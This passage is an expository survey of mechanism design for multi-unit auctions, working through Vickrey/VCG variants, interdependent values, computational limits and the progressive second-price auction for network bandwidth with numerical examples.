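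Randomization can give bidders a reason to report private budgets honestly. *Incentive Compatible Budget Elicitation in Multi-unit Auctions* (2009) proves that when the good is divisible, a bidder in the clinching auction never gains by understating its budget. The seller then only has to discourage overstatement, and the paper constructs a randomized auction that does this and is still Pareto optimal.

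### When rivals know something about the value

So far, each bidder has known what the good is worth to it. A company bidding for oil drilling rights may not know this, because a rival's geological test could change its estimate. As Perry and Reny (1999) point out in *An Ex-Post Efficient Auction*, such a company can't simply bid its value, because it doesn't know it.

Dasgupta and Maskin (2000), in *Efficient Auctions*, give an example with a single item. Three bidders have private pieces of information s₁, s₂ and s₃, and their values are

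v₁ = s₁ + ½s₂ + ¼s₃
v₂ = s₂ + ¼s₁ + ½s₃
v₃ = s₃.

Suppose s₁ and s₂ are both 1 and s₃ is close to 1. The item should go to the first bidder if s₃ is slightly below 1 and to the second if it is slightly above. But only the third bidder knows s₃. The first two can't take it into account in their bids, so a second-price auction will sometimes choose the wrong winner.

Dasgupta and Maskin's solution is to let bids depend on other bidders' values. With two bidders, each states what it would bid for every value the other might have. The seller then looks for a pair of values that fits both statements and gives the item to the bidder with the higher value. This works if a bidder's information affects its own value more than its rival's, at least where the two values are equal and highest.

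Without that condition, there may be no efficient auction. In another of Dasgupta and Maskin's examples, two companies want to drill on the same land, and only the first knows that it holds s units of oil. After costs, drilling is worth 2s − 1 to the first company and 3s − 2 to the second, so the second should drill whenever s is above 1. If s is 2, the first company would make 3 by drilling, so it will admit this only if the seller pays it at least 3 more for reporting 2 than for reporting a value that wins it the drilling rights. But if s is really 0.8, drilling is worth only 0.6 to the first company, so it would rather claim that s is 2 and take the larger payment.

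Perry and Reny extend conditional bids to many identical units. In their auction, bidders first report their private information, and the seller publishes the reports. Each bidder then makes a separate bid for every possible contest with a rival, such as its own third unit against that rival's first. The auction has an efficient equilibrium, and if values don't depend on other people's information, bidders bid their true values.

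Perry and Reny find that with only two bidders, Vickrey's original auction still has an efficient equilibrium, for any number of units. Each bidder bids what a unit would be worth to them if the rival's information made both value it equally. Suppose there is one unit, worth 2x + y to the first bidder, who knows x, and x + 2y to the second, who knows y. These values are equal when x = y, so the bids are 3x and 3y. If x is 3 and y is 2, the first bidder bids 9, wins, and pays 6 for a unit worth 8 to them. The second would have to pay 9 to win a unit worth 7 to them.

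Ausubel describes a further problem in the multi-unit Vickrey auction, which he calls a generalized winner's curse. Winning many units is worse news than winning a few, because it suggests that rivals had unfavorable information about the good. Bidders may therefore bid less for additional units even if every unit is worth the same to them. In the symmetric model he studies, the Vickrey auction has an efficient equilibrium only if all bidders want the same number of units and that number divides the supply exactly. This is the same condition under which a uniform price could be efficient with private values.

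These repairs don't restore dominance. In Perry and Reny's equilibrium, no bidder would want to change its bids after learning everyone's information, but only if the others have bid as the equilibrium requires. Dasgupta and Maskin also show that if a bidder's private information consists of several facts that one number can't summarize, no auction is efficient in general.

### When the best division is too hard to find

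The proof also requires the seller to find the division with the highest reported total. This is easy when marginal values fall, because the seller can fill the highest bids first. If bidders want all or nothing, the seller has to solve the knapsack problem of choosing which items to pack into a limited space, and no known method solves every large case quickly.

An obvious response is to use a fast method that usually finds a good division and to calculate the payments as before. Nisan and Ronen (2011), in *Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms*, show that this generally destroys honesty. Suppose a seller has ten units and fills bids in order of price per unit, skipping any that no longer fit:

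| Bidder | Units wanted | Value | Value per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 6 | 66 | 11 |
| Y | 5 | 50 | 10 |
| Z | 5 | 50 | 10 |

X wins, and neither Y nor Z fits into the four units left. The total value is 66, although Y and Z together would have produced 100. If Y instead claims a value of 60, or 12 per unit, the seller serves Y first, X no longer fits, and Z gets the rest. The others' total value falls from the 66 they would have had without Y to 50, so Y pays 16 and gains 34.

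That gain equals the increase in total value from 66 to 100. Y still wants the highest total, as in the original proof, but can now reach it only by lying to correct the seller's mistake. The lie is also risky, because if Z hadn't taken part, Y would have paid 66 for units worth 50 to it.

Honesty is still the best strategy if the seller limits the possible divisions in advance and always finds the best one on that shorter list. Computer scientists call such a rule maximal-in-range. The original proof still applies because an honest report leads the seller to the bidder's favorite among the divisions on offer. Nisan and Ronen proved that, for auctions of different items sold in combinations, truthful rules with VCG payments must be maximal-in-range, apart from differences that don't affect the total value. Dobzinski and Nisan (2014) state in *Mechanisms for Multi-Unit Auctions* that this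 result holds more generally.

Dobzinski and Nisan use this approach to build practical rules for identical units. The simplest rule divides the units into n² equal blocks, where n is the number of bidders, plus one block for any remainder, and finds the best way to hand out whole blocks. This always achieves at least half the best possible value. In the best possible division of the units, suppose the bidder who gets the most units accounts for at least half the total value. The seller can then give that bidder everything. Otherwise, the other bidders account for at least half the value, and taking away the largest bidder's units frees enough to round each of the others up to whole blocks.

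The seller can get closer to the best value with more computation. If each of n bidders submits a list of k quantities and prices, another of Dobzinski and Nisan's rules tries exact quantities for every group of up to t bidders and uses blocks for the rest. It achieves at least 1 − 1/(t + 1) of the best value, so t = 9 guarantees 90 percent. But the number of cases can reach (nk)ᵗ, which is 10¹⁸ when t = 9 and 20 bidders submit five entries each.

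Dobzinski and Nisan also prove that, with VCG payments, the computation must grow faster than any fixed power of the precision required, unless P = NP (meaning a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check). If the seller can learn about arbitrary schedules only by asking questions, guaranteeing more than half the value can take exponentially many questions, even with two bidders. *Multi-Unit Auctions* (2010) finds that other payments don't help much. It shows that no fast truthful rule can guarantee more than half the value if its allocation stays the same when all bids are multiplied by the same number.

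*On the Power of Randomization in Algorithmic Mechanism Design* (2009) also uses randomness, giving a fast rule that gets as close to the best value as the seller likes. Under this rule, honesty maximizes a bidder's average utility over the random choices, but the bidder might regret being honest after seeing how those choices turned out.

Nisan and Ronen suggest another approach: the seller keeps its imperfect method but lets bidders help improve the result. Each bidder can submit an appeal with its schedule, suggesting different inputs for the method. The seller judges the results by the declared schedules and keeps the best result. In the ten-unit example, Y could honestly report 50 and suggest running the method as if it had bid 60. The seller would find the division worth 100, and Y would get its units without lying. Honesty isn't a dominant strategy under this rule, because a bidder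 might overlook a lie that would have helped. But a bidder that knows of a useful lie can do at least as well by telling the truth and putting the lie in its appeal.

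## What if each bid is only one price and one quantity?

Lazar and Semret designed the progressive second-price (PSP) auction in 1998 for selling network bandwidth. It keeps the exclusion-compensation payment, but each bidder submits only a quantity and a unit price, which it can revise at any time. Two numbers can't describe a sloping demand schedule, so honest bidding is no longer a dominant strategy for most bidders. But under fairly mild conditions, a bidder that can see its rivals' current bids still has an honest reply with a payoff arbitrarily close to the best it could get.

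### Why Lazar and Semret wanted short bids

In the late 1990s, internet users typically paid a flat fee based on the size of their connection, so they had no reason to limit their use even when the network was congested. Lazar and Semret wanted prices that would follow demand from moment to moment, without requiring the network's owner to know in advance how much anyone valued capacity. They expected most bidders to be software agents buying capacity in bulk for uses such as private networks.

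Such agents might bid every second, so the messages had to be short and the seller's calculations simple. One earlier proposal put a bid in every packet of data, but routers would then have to sort packets by price and keep accounts for each one. Auctioning the capacity in many small units would take a huge number of messages, and the outcome could depend on the size of the units.

Lazar and Semret also considered bids that name a price and a budget. Such a rule might get bidders to reveal their budgets honestly, but the seller would have to work out how much each budget could buy. Bidders who name quantities work this out themselves, though they have to keep revising their requests as other bids change. Lazar and Semret thought naming quantities was better when there are many bidders. For I bidders, the seller can calculate every share and payment in a number of steps that grows with I².

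Buyers also reveal less information with short bids. Blazek and colleagues point out that a buyer reveals its marginal value only at the quantity it bids for.

### How the seller divides the good

Bidder i asks for a quantity qᵢ at a unit price pᵢ. The seller gives it the smaller of its request and whatever its rivals' requests at the same or higher prices leave over:

aᵢ = min(qᵢ, Q − total that rivals request at prices of pᵢ or more),

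or zero if those requests exceed Q. The charge is the exclusion-compensation payment, with each unit that a rival loses valued at that rival's bid price. Unless bids tie, the bidder takes units only from rivals that named lower prices, so it never pays more than its own price for any unit.

Ties can leave units unsold. Suppose two bidders ask for 60 and 70 units at a price of 4 when 100 are for sale. Each gets only what the other's request leaves, so they receive 30 and 40, and 30 units stay unsold. Lower bidders get none of these under Lazar and Semret's formula, because it subtracts the tied bidders' full requests, which add up to more than 100. This contradicts Lazar and Semret's remark that any lower bidders would get the leftover units.

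The tied bidders also pay too much. Each keeps the other from getting 30 more units, so each owes 120. If the first bidder asked for 30 units instead of 60, it would get the same 30 units for free, because the other bidder would then receive its full 70. Lazar and Semret were content with such a harsh rule because bidders will always prefer to change their bids, so ties won't occur in equilibrium.

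*A Note on Some Properties of an Efficient Network Resource Allocation Mechanism* (Beltrán, 2004) gives an example of how a tie can hurt one bidder without helping the other. An internet provider has 6.312 megabits per second to sell. Four customers ask for a total of 3.472, and a fifth asks for the whole channel at a price of 0.322, just below the lowest of their prices. The fifth gets the remaining 2.840. If it raises its price by 0.001, it ties with a customer who wants 1.544. The fifth still gets 2.840, but the customer it tied with now gets nothing, and 1.544 goes unsold.

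Later versions of the auction usually divide whatever is available among tied bidders in proportion to their requests. Jia and Caines credit this rule to Bruno Tuffin in *Probabilistic Analysis of the Rapid Convergence*. In the first example, the rule would give the two bidders about 46 and 54 units and leave nothing unsold.

### Why the seller can't reconstruct the schedules

Auction designers usually rely on the revelation principle. Under this principle, any auction's equilibrium outcome can also be achieved by a direct auction, in which bidders report all their private information and have an incentive to do so honestly. A designer can therefore look for the best direct auction and then, if the reports are too long to be practical, convert it into one with shorter messages.

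The conversion is straightforward only if each short message corresponds to one full report. A bid for 53 units at 7.05 could come from a firm with a marginal value of 15 − 0.15z, one with a marginal value of 20.3 − 0.25z, or one that values every unit at 7.05. The 53 units are worth about 584 in total to the first firm, 725 to the second, and 374 to the third. A seller that receives only the bid can't tell these firms apart, so it can't work out their schedules and run the VCG mechanism.

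Lazar and Semret therefore started with a rule for two-number bids and then proved that it has an equilibrium that divides the good almost efficiently. The rule is based on the assumption that, near the quantity requested, each extra unit is worth the bidder's stated price. They describe this as guessing the right conversion and building it into the auction from the start.

### Finding an honest reply

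In the PSP auction, a bid is truthful if its price equals the bidder's marginal value at the quantity requested. Every point on the bidder's demand curve is therefore a truthful bid, and the bidder still has to choose one.

Take a firm with a marginal value of θ′(z) = 15 − 0.15z, bidding against the five rivals in the 100-unit example: (100, 1), (10, 2), (20, 4), (20, 7) and (30, 12). Here is what some of its truthful bids would achieve:

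| Units requested | Truthful price | Units won | Payment | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10.50 | 30 | 40 | 342.5 |
| 40 | 9.00 | 40 | 80 | 400.0 |
| 53 | 7.05 | 53 | 141 | 443.3 |
| 60 | 6.00 | 50 | 120 | 442.5 |
| 80 | 3.00 | 30 | 40 | 342.5 |

Asking for 80 units is no better than asking for 30, because the honest price for 80 is too low to beat most rivals.

Lazar and Semret give a recipe for choosing the bid:

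1. Draw the residual price schedule, P(z), from the rivals' current bids.
2. Find z*, the largest quantity at which the firm's marginal value is still at least P(z).
3. Step back from z* by ε/θ′(0), where ε is the largest loss the firm will accept compared with its best possible bid.
4. Ask for that quantity, and name the marginal value there as the price.

In this example, the 51st to 70th units cost 7 each. The firm's marginal value falls to 7 at z* = (15 − 7)/0.15 = 53.33 units. If ε is 5, the firm reduces this quantity by 5/15, or a third of a unit, and bids for 53 units at a price of 15 − 0.15 × 53 = 7.05. It wins all 53. The first 50 cost 120 and the last three cost 21, so it pays 141.

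The firm asks for slightly less than 53.33 units to avoid a tie. At 53.33 units, its honest price would be exactly 7, the same as a rival's, and it would get only 50 units. The smaller quantity raises its honest price just above the rival's.

Ties aside, a bidder that wins z units pays the area under the residual price schedule up to z, whatever price it named, so its bid affects its payoff only by changing how many units it wins. Every unit before z* is worth at least what it costs, and every unit after z* is worth at most what it costs, so no bid can do better than winning z* units. The honest bid gives up the last ε/θ′(0) of them, and since no unit is worth more than θ′(0), it loses at most ε.

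The actual loss is usually much smaller, because the units given up are worth little more than they would cost. The firm's utility is 443.325 with the honest bid and would be 443.333 with exactly 53.33 units, a loss of less than 0.01. The loss is larger when the demand curve crosses the staircase at one of its jumps. If the rival at 7 had bid 10, z* would be 50 units, and the firm would lose about 1.2 by giving up a third of a unit, at a value of about 7.5 per unit and a cost of 4 per unit.

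Any honest bid for between about 49 and just under 73.33 units also comes within 5 of the best result. The firm has little reason to care which of these bids it makes, but the other bidders may. The rival at 12 pays 115 for its 30 units if the firm asks for 53. If the firm asks for 60, that rival pays 140, because the firm then has 10 units of unmet demand that count against the rival. The seller's revenue can therefore vary widely even with the same set of bidders.

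### When the recipe works

The bidder's demand has to be elastic, which in Lazar and Semret means that the bidder's marginal value is continuous, never rises and never drops below zero. While marginal value is positive, it must fall by at least some minimum amount with each additional unit. It can reach zero and stay there, as it would for a user whose line can't carry any more data.

Lazar and Semret justify this assumption for bandwidth using information theory. A sender with less capacity has to compress its signal more, which introduces errors. The capacity is worth the value of a perfect signal minus the cost of those errors. For a stream of independent, normally distributed numbers, with the cost of an error proportional to its square, each additional bit per number can cut the expected cost by three quarters. The first bit therefore removes 75 percent of the original cost, the second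 about 19 percent and the third about 5 percent. Some models of video don't follow this pattern, but Lazar and Semret note that real compression software almost always does.

A firm that values every unit equally doesn't have elastic demand in this sense, so its problem is easier. The sixth firm from the earlier sections, which values each of the 100 units at 10, can express its whole schedule in the bid (100, 10). Ties aside, this bid is a dominant strategy, as it would be in the VCG mechanism.

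The recipe also requires the rivals together to ask for at least the whole supply at positive prices. Otherwise some units are free, and the recipe may set a price of zero for a bidder with no use for more units. If another bidder also asks for the free units at zero, the tie could leave this bidder with nothing. Any positive reserve price solves the problem because it acts as the seller's own bid for the whole supply. *Reserve price in progressive second price auctions* notes that the level of the reserve is the only choice left open in the auction's design.

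The bidder must also know its rivals' current bids, so the seller has to publish them. The VCG mechanism doesn't require this.

Budgets are easier to handle here than when bidders report full schedules. If the firm above can spend only 120, it can afford at most 50 units, so it starts from 50 instead of 53.33 and reduces its request slightly, to 49.67 units at 7.55. The bid is still truthful, and the firm pays 118.67. But its payment can rise if its rivals later raise their bids, and it may then have to ask for less. Blazek and colleagues leave budgets out of their simulations partly for this reason.

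### When every bidder replies this way

One bidder's reply changes the prices the others face, so they may want to revise their bids too. Lazar and Semret prove that if demand is elastic and the reserve price is positive, the auction has a truthful ε-Nash equilibrium for any ε > 0, meaning a set of truthful bids where no bidder can gain more than ε by changing its own bid.

The proof uses the fact that the quantity in a truthful bid determines its price. A set of truthful bids from I bidders can therefore be written as a list of I quantities, each between 0 and Q. The recipe turns any such list into a new one, in which each bidder's quantity is its reply to the others' old bids. An equilibrium is a list that the recipe leaves unchanged.

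To show that such a list exists, Lazar and Semret first prove that the replies are continuous, meaning that a small enough change in the rivals' bids changes the reply only slightly. Such a change moves the staircase a little, and because the demand curve slopes, the point where the two cross also moves only a little. If the curve were flat, raising one step slightly could move the crossing by the whole width of the step. The proof also relies on the reserve price, which keeps the staircase above zero.

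They then apply Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which guarantees that any continuous rule turning such lists of quantities into lists of the same kind leaves at least one list unchanged. With a single quantity, the rule's graph is a continuous curve from the left side of a square to the right side, which must meet the diagonal somewhere. At the unchanged list, every bidder's honest bid is already that bidder's reply to the others. Since each reply is within ε of the best possible bid, honest or not, nobody can gain more than ε by lying.

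For example, suppose 100 units are for sale with a reserve price of 2, and two bidders each have marginal values of 15 − 0.15z. Each asks for 49.83 units at 7.525. Either bidder could take up to 50.17 units at the reserve price, but beyond that it would pay 7.525 for units worth less than 7.5. So z* is 50.17, and reducing this by a third of a unit gives 49.83 again. Both bidders get the quantity they asked for and each pays the reserve price for every unit, about 100 per bidder, while the seller keeps the remaining third of a unit.

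Brouwer's theorem shows that an equilibrium exists, but it doesn't show that bidders who keep responding to each other's bids will reach it. The result also assumes that the set of bidders never changes. *The Progressive Second Price Mechanism in a Stochastic Environment* lets bidders arrive and leave at random and finds that this can lead to very different outcomes.

### How much value can be lost

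In an efficient division, everyone who holds some of the good has the same marginal value. In a truthful ε-Nash equilibrium, these values can differ slightly, because a bidder won't bother to revise its bid for a gain smaller than ε. Lazar and Semret prove that the total value falls short of the maximum by at most

4Q√(εκ).

Here κ is a cap on how steeply demand can slope: no bidder's marginal value may fall by κ or more per unit.

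Their argument looks at one bidder that could take units from another. Suppose i's marginal value is higher than j's by D, and j holds more than √(ε/κ) units. Then i can outbid j for √(ε/κ) of those units, paying at most j's marginal value for each. As it does so, its own marginal value falls by at most κ × √(ε/κ) = √(εκ). It therefore gains at least

√(ε/κ) × (D − √(εκ)).

If D were 2√(εκ) or more, the gain would be at least ε, and the bids wouldn't be in equilibrium. So D must be less than 2√(εκ), and all the holders' marginal values lie within that distance of some common level. Moving a unit from one holder to another can add at most 4√(εκ), and there are only Q units to move.

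The bound also requires two conditions. First, no bidder can have a budget limit, because a bidder that has run out of money can't take units from a rival, however much it values them. Lazar and Semret say that the outcome should still be efficient with budget limits as long as no bidder combines a very high demand with a very low budget. Second, every bidder that wins anything must win more than √(ε/κ) units, so that there are enough units for a rival to take.

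With the two bidders above, ε = 5 and κ just above 0.15, the smallest allowed share is about 5.8 units. One equilibrium that meets this condition is a 54–46 split, with bids of (54, 6.9) and (46, 8.1). The second bidder would like eight more units, but after paying 6.9 for each, it would gain only 4.8 in total. The split is worth 1,122.6, which is 2.4 less than the 1,125 from an equal split.

The bound for this case is about 346, over a hundred times the actual loss. It is similarly loose for larger auctions. In the 100-buyer simulation by Blazek and colleagues, the total value was about 15,545 and the formula gives a bound of about 5,660, but they describe the allocations as nearly value-maximizing.

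Any units the seller keeps also count as a share. In the equilibrium where both bidders asked for 49.83 units, the seller keeps about a third of a unit, far below the minimum share, so the bound doesn't formally apply. This hardly matters here, because the leftover is worth only about 2.5 to either bidder.

A seller that wants a tighter bound can lower ε, which Lazar and Semret interpret as a fee for each new bid. Halving the bound requires cutting the fee to a quarter, and bidders will then make more small revisions before they stop. A low fee also makes honest bids more informative, since Maillé (2007), in *Market clearing price and equilibria of the progressive second price mechanism*, shows that when bidders are honest, every user's equilibrium bid price approaches the market-clearing price as the fee approaches zero.

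### Why this is weaker than dominance

A bidder that submits a full schedule can bid truthfully without knowing anything about its rivals. But in the PSP auction, a bidder with sloping demand has no bid, truthful or not, that is good whatever its rivals do. Suppose the firm with a marginal value of 15 − 0.15z has one rival, which asks for all 100 units at a price of either 3 or 9. The firm would like 80 units if the rival's price is 3 and 40 if it is 9.

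- If the firm names a price of 9 or less, it wins nothing against a rival at 9, when it could have made 120.
- If it names a price above 9, it wins its full request in both cases. It does best by compromising on 60 units, which loses 30 compared with the best reply in either case.

So every possible bid loses at least 30 in one of the two cases. An honest bid always loses at least 120 in one of them, because its price can't be above 9 unless it asks for fewer than 40 units. If the firm could submit its full schedule, it would get the best result in both. Beltrán suggests that the two numbers in a bid instead give the height and slope of a straight demand line. This firm could then report its whole schedule with the numbers 15 and 0.15.

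The guarantee is also approximate. In the 100-unit example, the firm could bid for 53.33 units at a price of 8, above its marginal value, to avoid the tie at 7 and win exactly the quantity it wants. The firm gains less than 0.01 from lying in this case, but the theorem allows gains of up to ε.

A more serious weakness is that the theorem holds the rivals' bids fixed, so it doesn't rule out bids meant to change what rivals do next. Suppose the same two identical bidders face a reserve price of 2, and the first opens by bidding 9 per unit for 60 units, although its marginal value at 60 is only 6. The second bidder follows the recipe. It can get 40 units at the reserve price and would pay 9 for each additional unit, so it bids 9.05 per unit for 39.67 units.

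Neither bidder can now gain more than 5 by changing its bid. The first bidder gets 60 units at the reserve price, for a utility of 510, while no truthful ε-Nash equilibrium would give it more than about 484. It would do equally well by bidding its honest price of 6 if the second bidder's bid stayed the same. But the second bidder could then gain about 30 by taking some of the first bidder's units, which the first bidder prevents by bidding 9.

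The division is worth about 17 less than an equal split. The efficiency bound doesn't cover this outcome, because it applies only when everyone is truthful. Making ε smaller wouldn't help much, since the same opening bid still wastes 15 as ε approaches zero. Lazar and Semret call their bidding procedure selfish and short-sighted, because it never accepts a temporary loss for a later gain.

*Imperfect best-response mechanisms* (2012) sets a stricter test for repeated bidding: a procedure is incentive compatible if no player can raise its total utility by responding differently while everyone else follows the procedure. In *Best-Response Mechanisms* (2011), Nisan, Schapira and colleagues identify a class of games in which always giving the best immediate reply passes this test. In *Best-Response Auctions* (2011), they prove that it also passes in the generalized second-price auction, which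 is used to sell advertising positions, and in auctions where each bidder wants only one item. In both, the bidding ends at the VCG outcome. The opening bid of 60 at 9 shows that honest replies in the PSP auction can fail the test.

Even when honesty is a dominant strategy in each round, it may not be the best strategy over many rounds. *Auctions Between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) studies people who bid through software that learns from past rounds. In repeated second-price auctions, users can gain by giving their own software a false value. In repeated first-price auctions, where the winner pays its own bid, telling the software the truth is a dominant strategy. The paper doesn't study the PSP auction, but Lazar and Semret expected software agents to do most of the bidding there too.

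## Does that payment measure the real harm to the other bidders?

The PSP charge often doesn't measure the real harm to the other bidders, because it depends only on their current requests, and bidders request less when they face competition. If every rival has already cut its request to what it can get, removing one bidder from the calculation wouldn't give the others any more. That bidder then pays nothing, even if its rivals would have bought much more if it had never joined the auction.

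### Two bidders who pay nothing

Suppose A and B compete for 100 units with no reserve price. Each has a marginal value of 20 − 0.2z and truthfully bids for 50 units at a price of 10.

Neither bidder can do better by changing its bid. A gets its 50 units for free because B has asked for only 50. Each additional unit would cost A 10 and is worth less than that to it. B is in the same position, so the bids are an exact Nash equilibrium. The split is also efficient, because A and B have the same marginal value.

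To calculate A's payment, the seller removes A's bid and divides the good again. B still asks for 50 units and gets 50, so A pays nothing. If the bidders had reported full schedules, the seller would have known that B values 100 units at 1,000 and 50 units at 750. Under the VCG mechanism, A would therefore pay the difference of 250, and so would B. The seller would earn 500 instead of nothing for the same division of the good.

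Blazek and colleagues explain the gap by distinguishing two kinds of externality, meaning the loss that one buyer's presence causes the others. The instantaneous externality is what the others would gain if the seller ignored the buyer's bid now and left every other bid unchanged. The true externality is what they would have gained if the buyer had never taken part. The PSP auction charges the instantaneous externality. But B asks for only 50 units because A's bid has made the rest too expensive, so B's bid already reflects the harm A has done.

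This also weakens the argument for honest bidding. In the VCG mechanism, a bidder can't influence W, the total value the others would get without it. In the PSP auction, the seller calculates the equivalent figure from bids the others have revised in response to this bidder. Its current bid can't change that figure, but its earlier bids may already have lowered it. In the previous section, the opening bid of 60 units at 9 lowered it by getting the rival to cut its request to 39.67 units.

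### Why the charge is too low

When the rivals bid truthfully, the PSP charge never exceeds the value they actually lose, but it can be less for two reasons.

As Lazar and Semret acknowledge, the auction values each unit a rival is missing at that rival's bid price. A truthful price is the marginal value of the last unit requested, and the missing units before it are worth at least as much. The rival also can't receive more than it requested when the seller divides the good again, even if it would have wanted more.

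Adding a bidder C with a marginal value of 9 − 0.1z shows both effects. A and B bid as before. C can't win anything at a price worth paying, but suppose it has truthfully asked for 40 units at 5. If the seller removes A's bid, C gets its 40 units, B still gets 50, and 10 units go unsold. A therefore pays 40 × 5 = 200.

Those 40 units are really worth 280 to C. If A had not taken part, the best division would have given 70 units to B and 30 to C, raising their combined value by 385. A therefore pays 185 less than the harm it causes, since its payment is only 200. The low price accounts for 80 of that shortfall and the fixed requests for the other 105.

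An untruthful rival can push the charge too high instead. If C asked for 50 units at 9.9, it would still win nothing, but A would pay 495.

A seller can narrow the gap by letting each bidder submit several quantities and prices. *Multi-bid versus pregressive second price auctions in a stochastic environment* reports that such bids increase both revenue and total value when users come and go.

### The same division at many different prices

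C wins nothing whatever truthful bid it makes, so it has no reason to prefer one over another. Its choice still determines what A and B pay:

| C's bid | A pays | B pays | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bid | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 units at 8 | 80 | 80 | 160 |
| 40 units at 5 | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| 80 units at 1 | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Every row is an exact equilibrium in which A and B get 50 units each. The full VCG payments would be 385 each, or 770 in total.

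The order in which bidders arrive can determine which equilibrium they reach. Suppose A opens by asking for 60 units at 8. C arrives next and asks for the remaining 40 at its honest price of 5. B then joins, and A and B settle on 50 units each at 10. C gets nothing, but it would gain nothing by withdrawing its bid, so the bid stays in place and A and B each pay 200. If C had arrived last, it would have seen that it couldn't win and might not have bid, in which case A and B would have paid nothing.

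Maillé and Tuffin (2003), in *A Progressive Second Price Mechanism with a Sanction Bid from Excluded Players*, identify this as one of two drawbacks of the PSP auction, because changing the order of bidding can change the equilibrium and the seller's revenue. The other is that the first bidder has no interest in revealing its true valuation. They propose that bidders who are shut out be required to submit a special bid, which raises the cost to the others. In the example, this would stop the winners' payments from depending on whatever bid C happened to leave behind. It's less clear how it would help when only A and B take part, since neither is shut out.

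The bid prices vary much less than the payments because, by Maillé's result, they are close to the market-clearing price when the bid fee is small. In this example, that can only apply to the winners, since C can't truthfully bid above 9. A and B both bid 10, the price at which total demand equals 100 units. The seller can therefore learn the clearing price from the bids while earning far less than the 1,000 that selling all 100 units at that price would bring in.

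### Zero revenue with a hundred buyers

In the equilibrium that Lazar and Semret used to prove that a truthful one exists, everyone pays only the reserve price, because each bidder always asks for an amount it will receive in full. They pointed this out and saw an advantage in it, since budget limits stop mattering if the reserve price or the shares are small enough.

In practice, bidders may stop revising before they reach this point. Suppose only A and B bid, and B asks for 57 units at 8.6 instead of 50 at 10. B still gets 50 units for free, but A now pays 8.6 for each of the 7 units that B wanted and didn't get, or 60.2 in total. If ε is 5, neither bidder will revise, because A could gain at most 4.9 and B could gain nothing. Two identical bidders with identical shares can therefore pay different amounts.

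Blazek and colleagues remove this leftover demand by having each buyer cut its request to halfway between what it asked for and what it received. In this "compromise bid", the buyer offers its honest price for the new quantity. Buyers alternate between compromise bids and honest replies computed with Lazar and Semret's method, and they send an honest reply only if it gains them at least ε.

B's first compromise bid would be 53.5 units at 9.3, which would cut A's payment from about 60 to 33. The next would be 51.75 units at 9.65, which would reduce A's payment to 17. B's own share and payment never change, so it has no reason to send these bids, and a bidding fee would discourage it from doing so. Blazek and colleagues don't claim that rational buyers would behave this way.

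In their simulation with 100 buyers and 1,000 units, ε is 5. Each buyer's marginal value starts somewhere between 10 and 20 and falls in a straight line to zero at a quantity between 50 and 100. The buyers take turns, and their messages arrive without delay. Blazek and colleagues keep the valuations fixed and average the results over 100 sets of random opening bids. Apart from the zero revenue in the first row, the standard deviations are all below one percent of the averages:

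| Reserve price | Average bid price | Units sold | Revenue | Buyers' total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.40 | about 1,000 | 0 | 15,545 |
| 12 | 13.37 | 1,000 | 12,000 | 3,537 |
| 14 | 14.12 | 787 | 11,021 | 1,602 |
| 16 | 16.13 | 334 | 5,344 | 441 |

As in the earlier table, total value (the sum of the last two columns) barely changes as the reserve rises to 12, but falls sharply above that.

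With no reserve, the charge of zero is far below the true harm. About 60 buyers win something, averaging roughly 16 units each. If one of them had stayed away, the others would have divided its units among themselves, and because so many buyers would have shared them, their marginal values would have stayed close to 13.4. The full VCG payments would therefore total more than 13,000.

Ordinary bidding, without compromise bids, could also end up at zero revenue. Blazek and colleagues note that buyers who start at a zero-revenue equilibrium will stay there, and that any truthful bids close enough to it are also an ε-Nash equilibrium with very low revenue. Random opening bids could therefore land there by chance, but with 100 buyers this must be extremely unlikely, because nearly all of the opening requests would have to be close to the right size at once. More realistically, some buyers might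 agree to make compromise bids, perhaps by organizing on social media. Blazek and colleagues leave open whether that would be enough if everyone else kept bidding in the ordinary way.

### What a reserve price repairs

A reserve price sets a minimum for revenue and also makes it more predictable, because a buyer pays between the reserve and its own bid price for each unit. If the winners all bid about 13.4, a reserve of 12 means they pay between 12 and about 13.4 per unit. Blazek and colleagues keep this reserve for their later experiments with delayed messages.

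The reserve also brings the PSP payment closer to the VCG payment, as long as the VCG calculation treats the reserve as the seller's own value for a unit. In the case with only A and B, both bidding for 50 units at 10, each would pay:

| Reserve price | PSP payment | VCG payment with the same reserve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 250 |
| 5 | 250 | 312.5 |
| 9 | 450 | 452.5 |

But this agreement can be misleading if the seller has no use for unsold bandwidth, because a reserve of 9 then doesn't reflect a real loss. B still loses only 250 because of A, but A now pays 450. With 100 buyers, the reserve is much closer to the real harm, because other buyers would have valued each unit at about 13.4. A reserve just below the clearing price is therefore a reasonable substitute for the full VCG payment in a large market, but it can overcharge buyers when there are only a few.

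To set such a reserve, the seller has to know roughly where the market clears. If the buyers' total demand at the reserve price is less than the supply, some units will go unsold. For A and B, total demand at a price of P is 200 − 10P, so a reserve above 10 would leave units unsold. Blazek and colleagues state the general condition but don't pursue it, because the PSP auction is meant for sellers who don't know the buyers' schedules.

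Setting the reserve too high can cost much more than setting it too low. If the clearing price in the simulation is about 13.4, a reserve just below it would raise nearly 13,400. A reserve of 12 is 1.4 too low and raises about 1,400 less, all of which the buyers keep. A reserve of 14 is only 0.6 too high, but the seller loses about 2,400 and the buyers are worse off too.

A seller may still prefer a reserve above the clearing price. Suppose it has 150 units instead of 100 to sell to A and B. The market then clears at 5, and a reserve just below that raises about 750. A reserve just below 10 raises about 1,000 from roughly 100 units but leaves the other 50 idle, which destroys about 375 of value. In *Reserve price in progressive second price auctions*, Delenda, Maillé and Tuffin look for the reserve that earns the network the most. They assume that the seller knows the users' demand functions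 and the probability of each number of users, which is far more than it could learn from the two numbers in a PSP bid.

The number of bidders matters because it changes the clearing price. With 100 units for sale, a reserve of 9 works well when both A and B bid. If only A bids, it buys 55 units, and the other 45, which would have been worth about 200 to it, go unused. If a third identical bidder joins A and B, the market clears at about 13.3, and the reserve is much lower than it could be.

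Maillé's result suggests a way to set the reserve with less information. A seller that runs the auction regularly could set the reserve slightly below the winners' bid prices from the previous sale. This would work only while demand stays fairly steady, and buyers who expected it would have a reason to bid lower prices in the earlier sale.

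## Does repeated bidding settle down?

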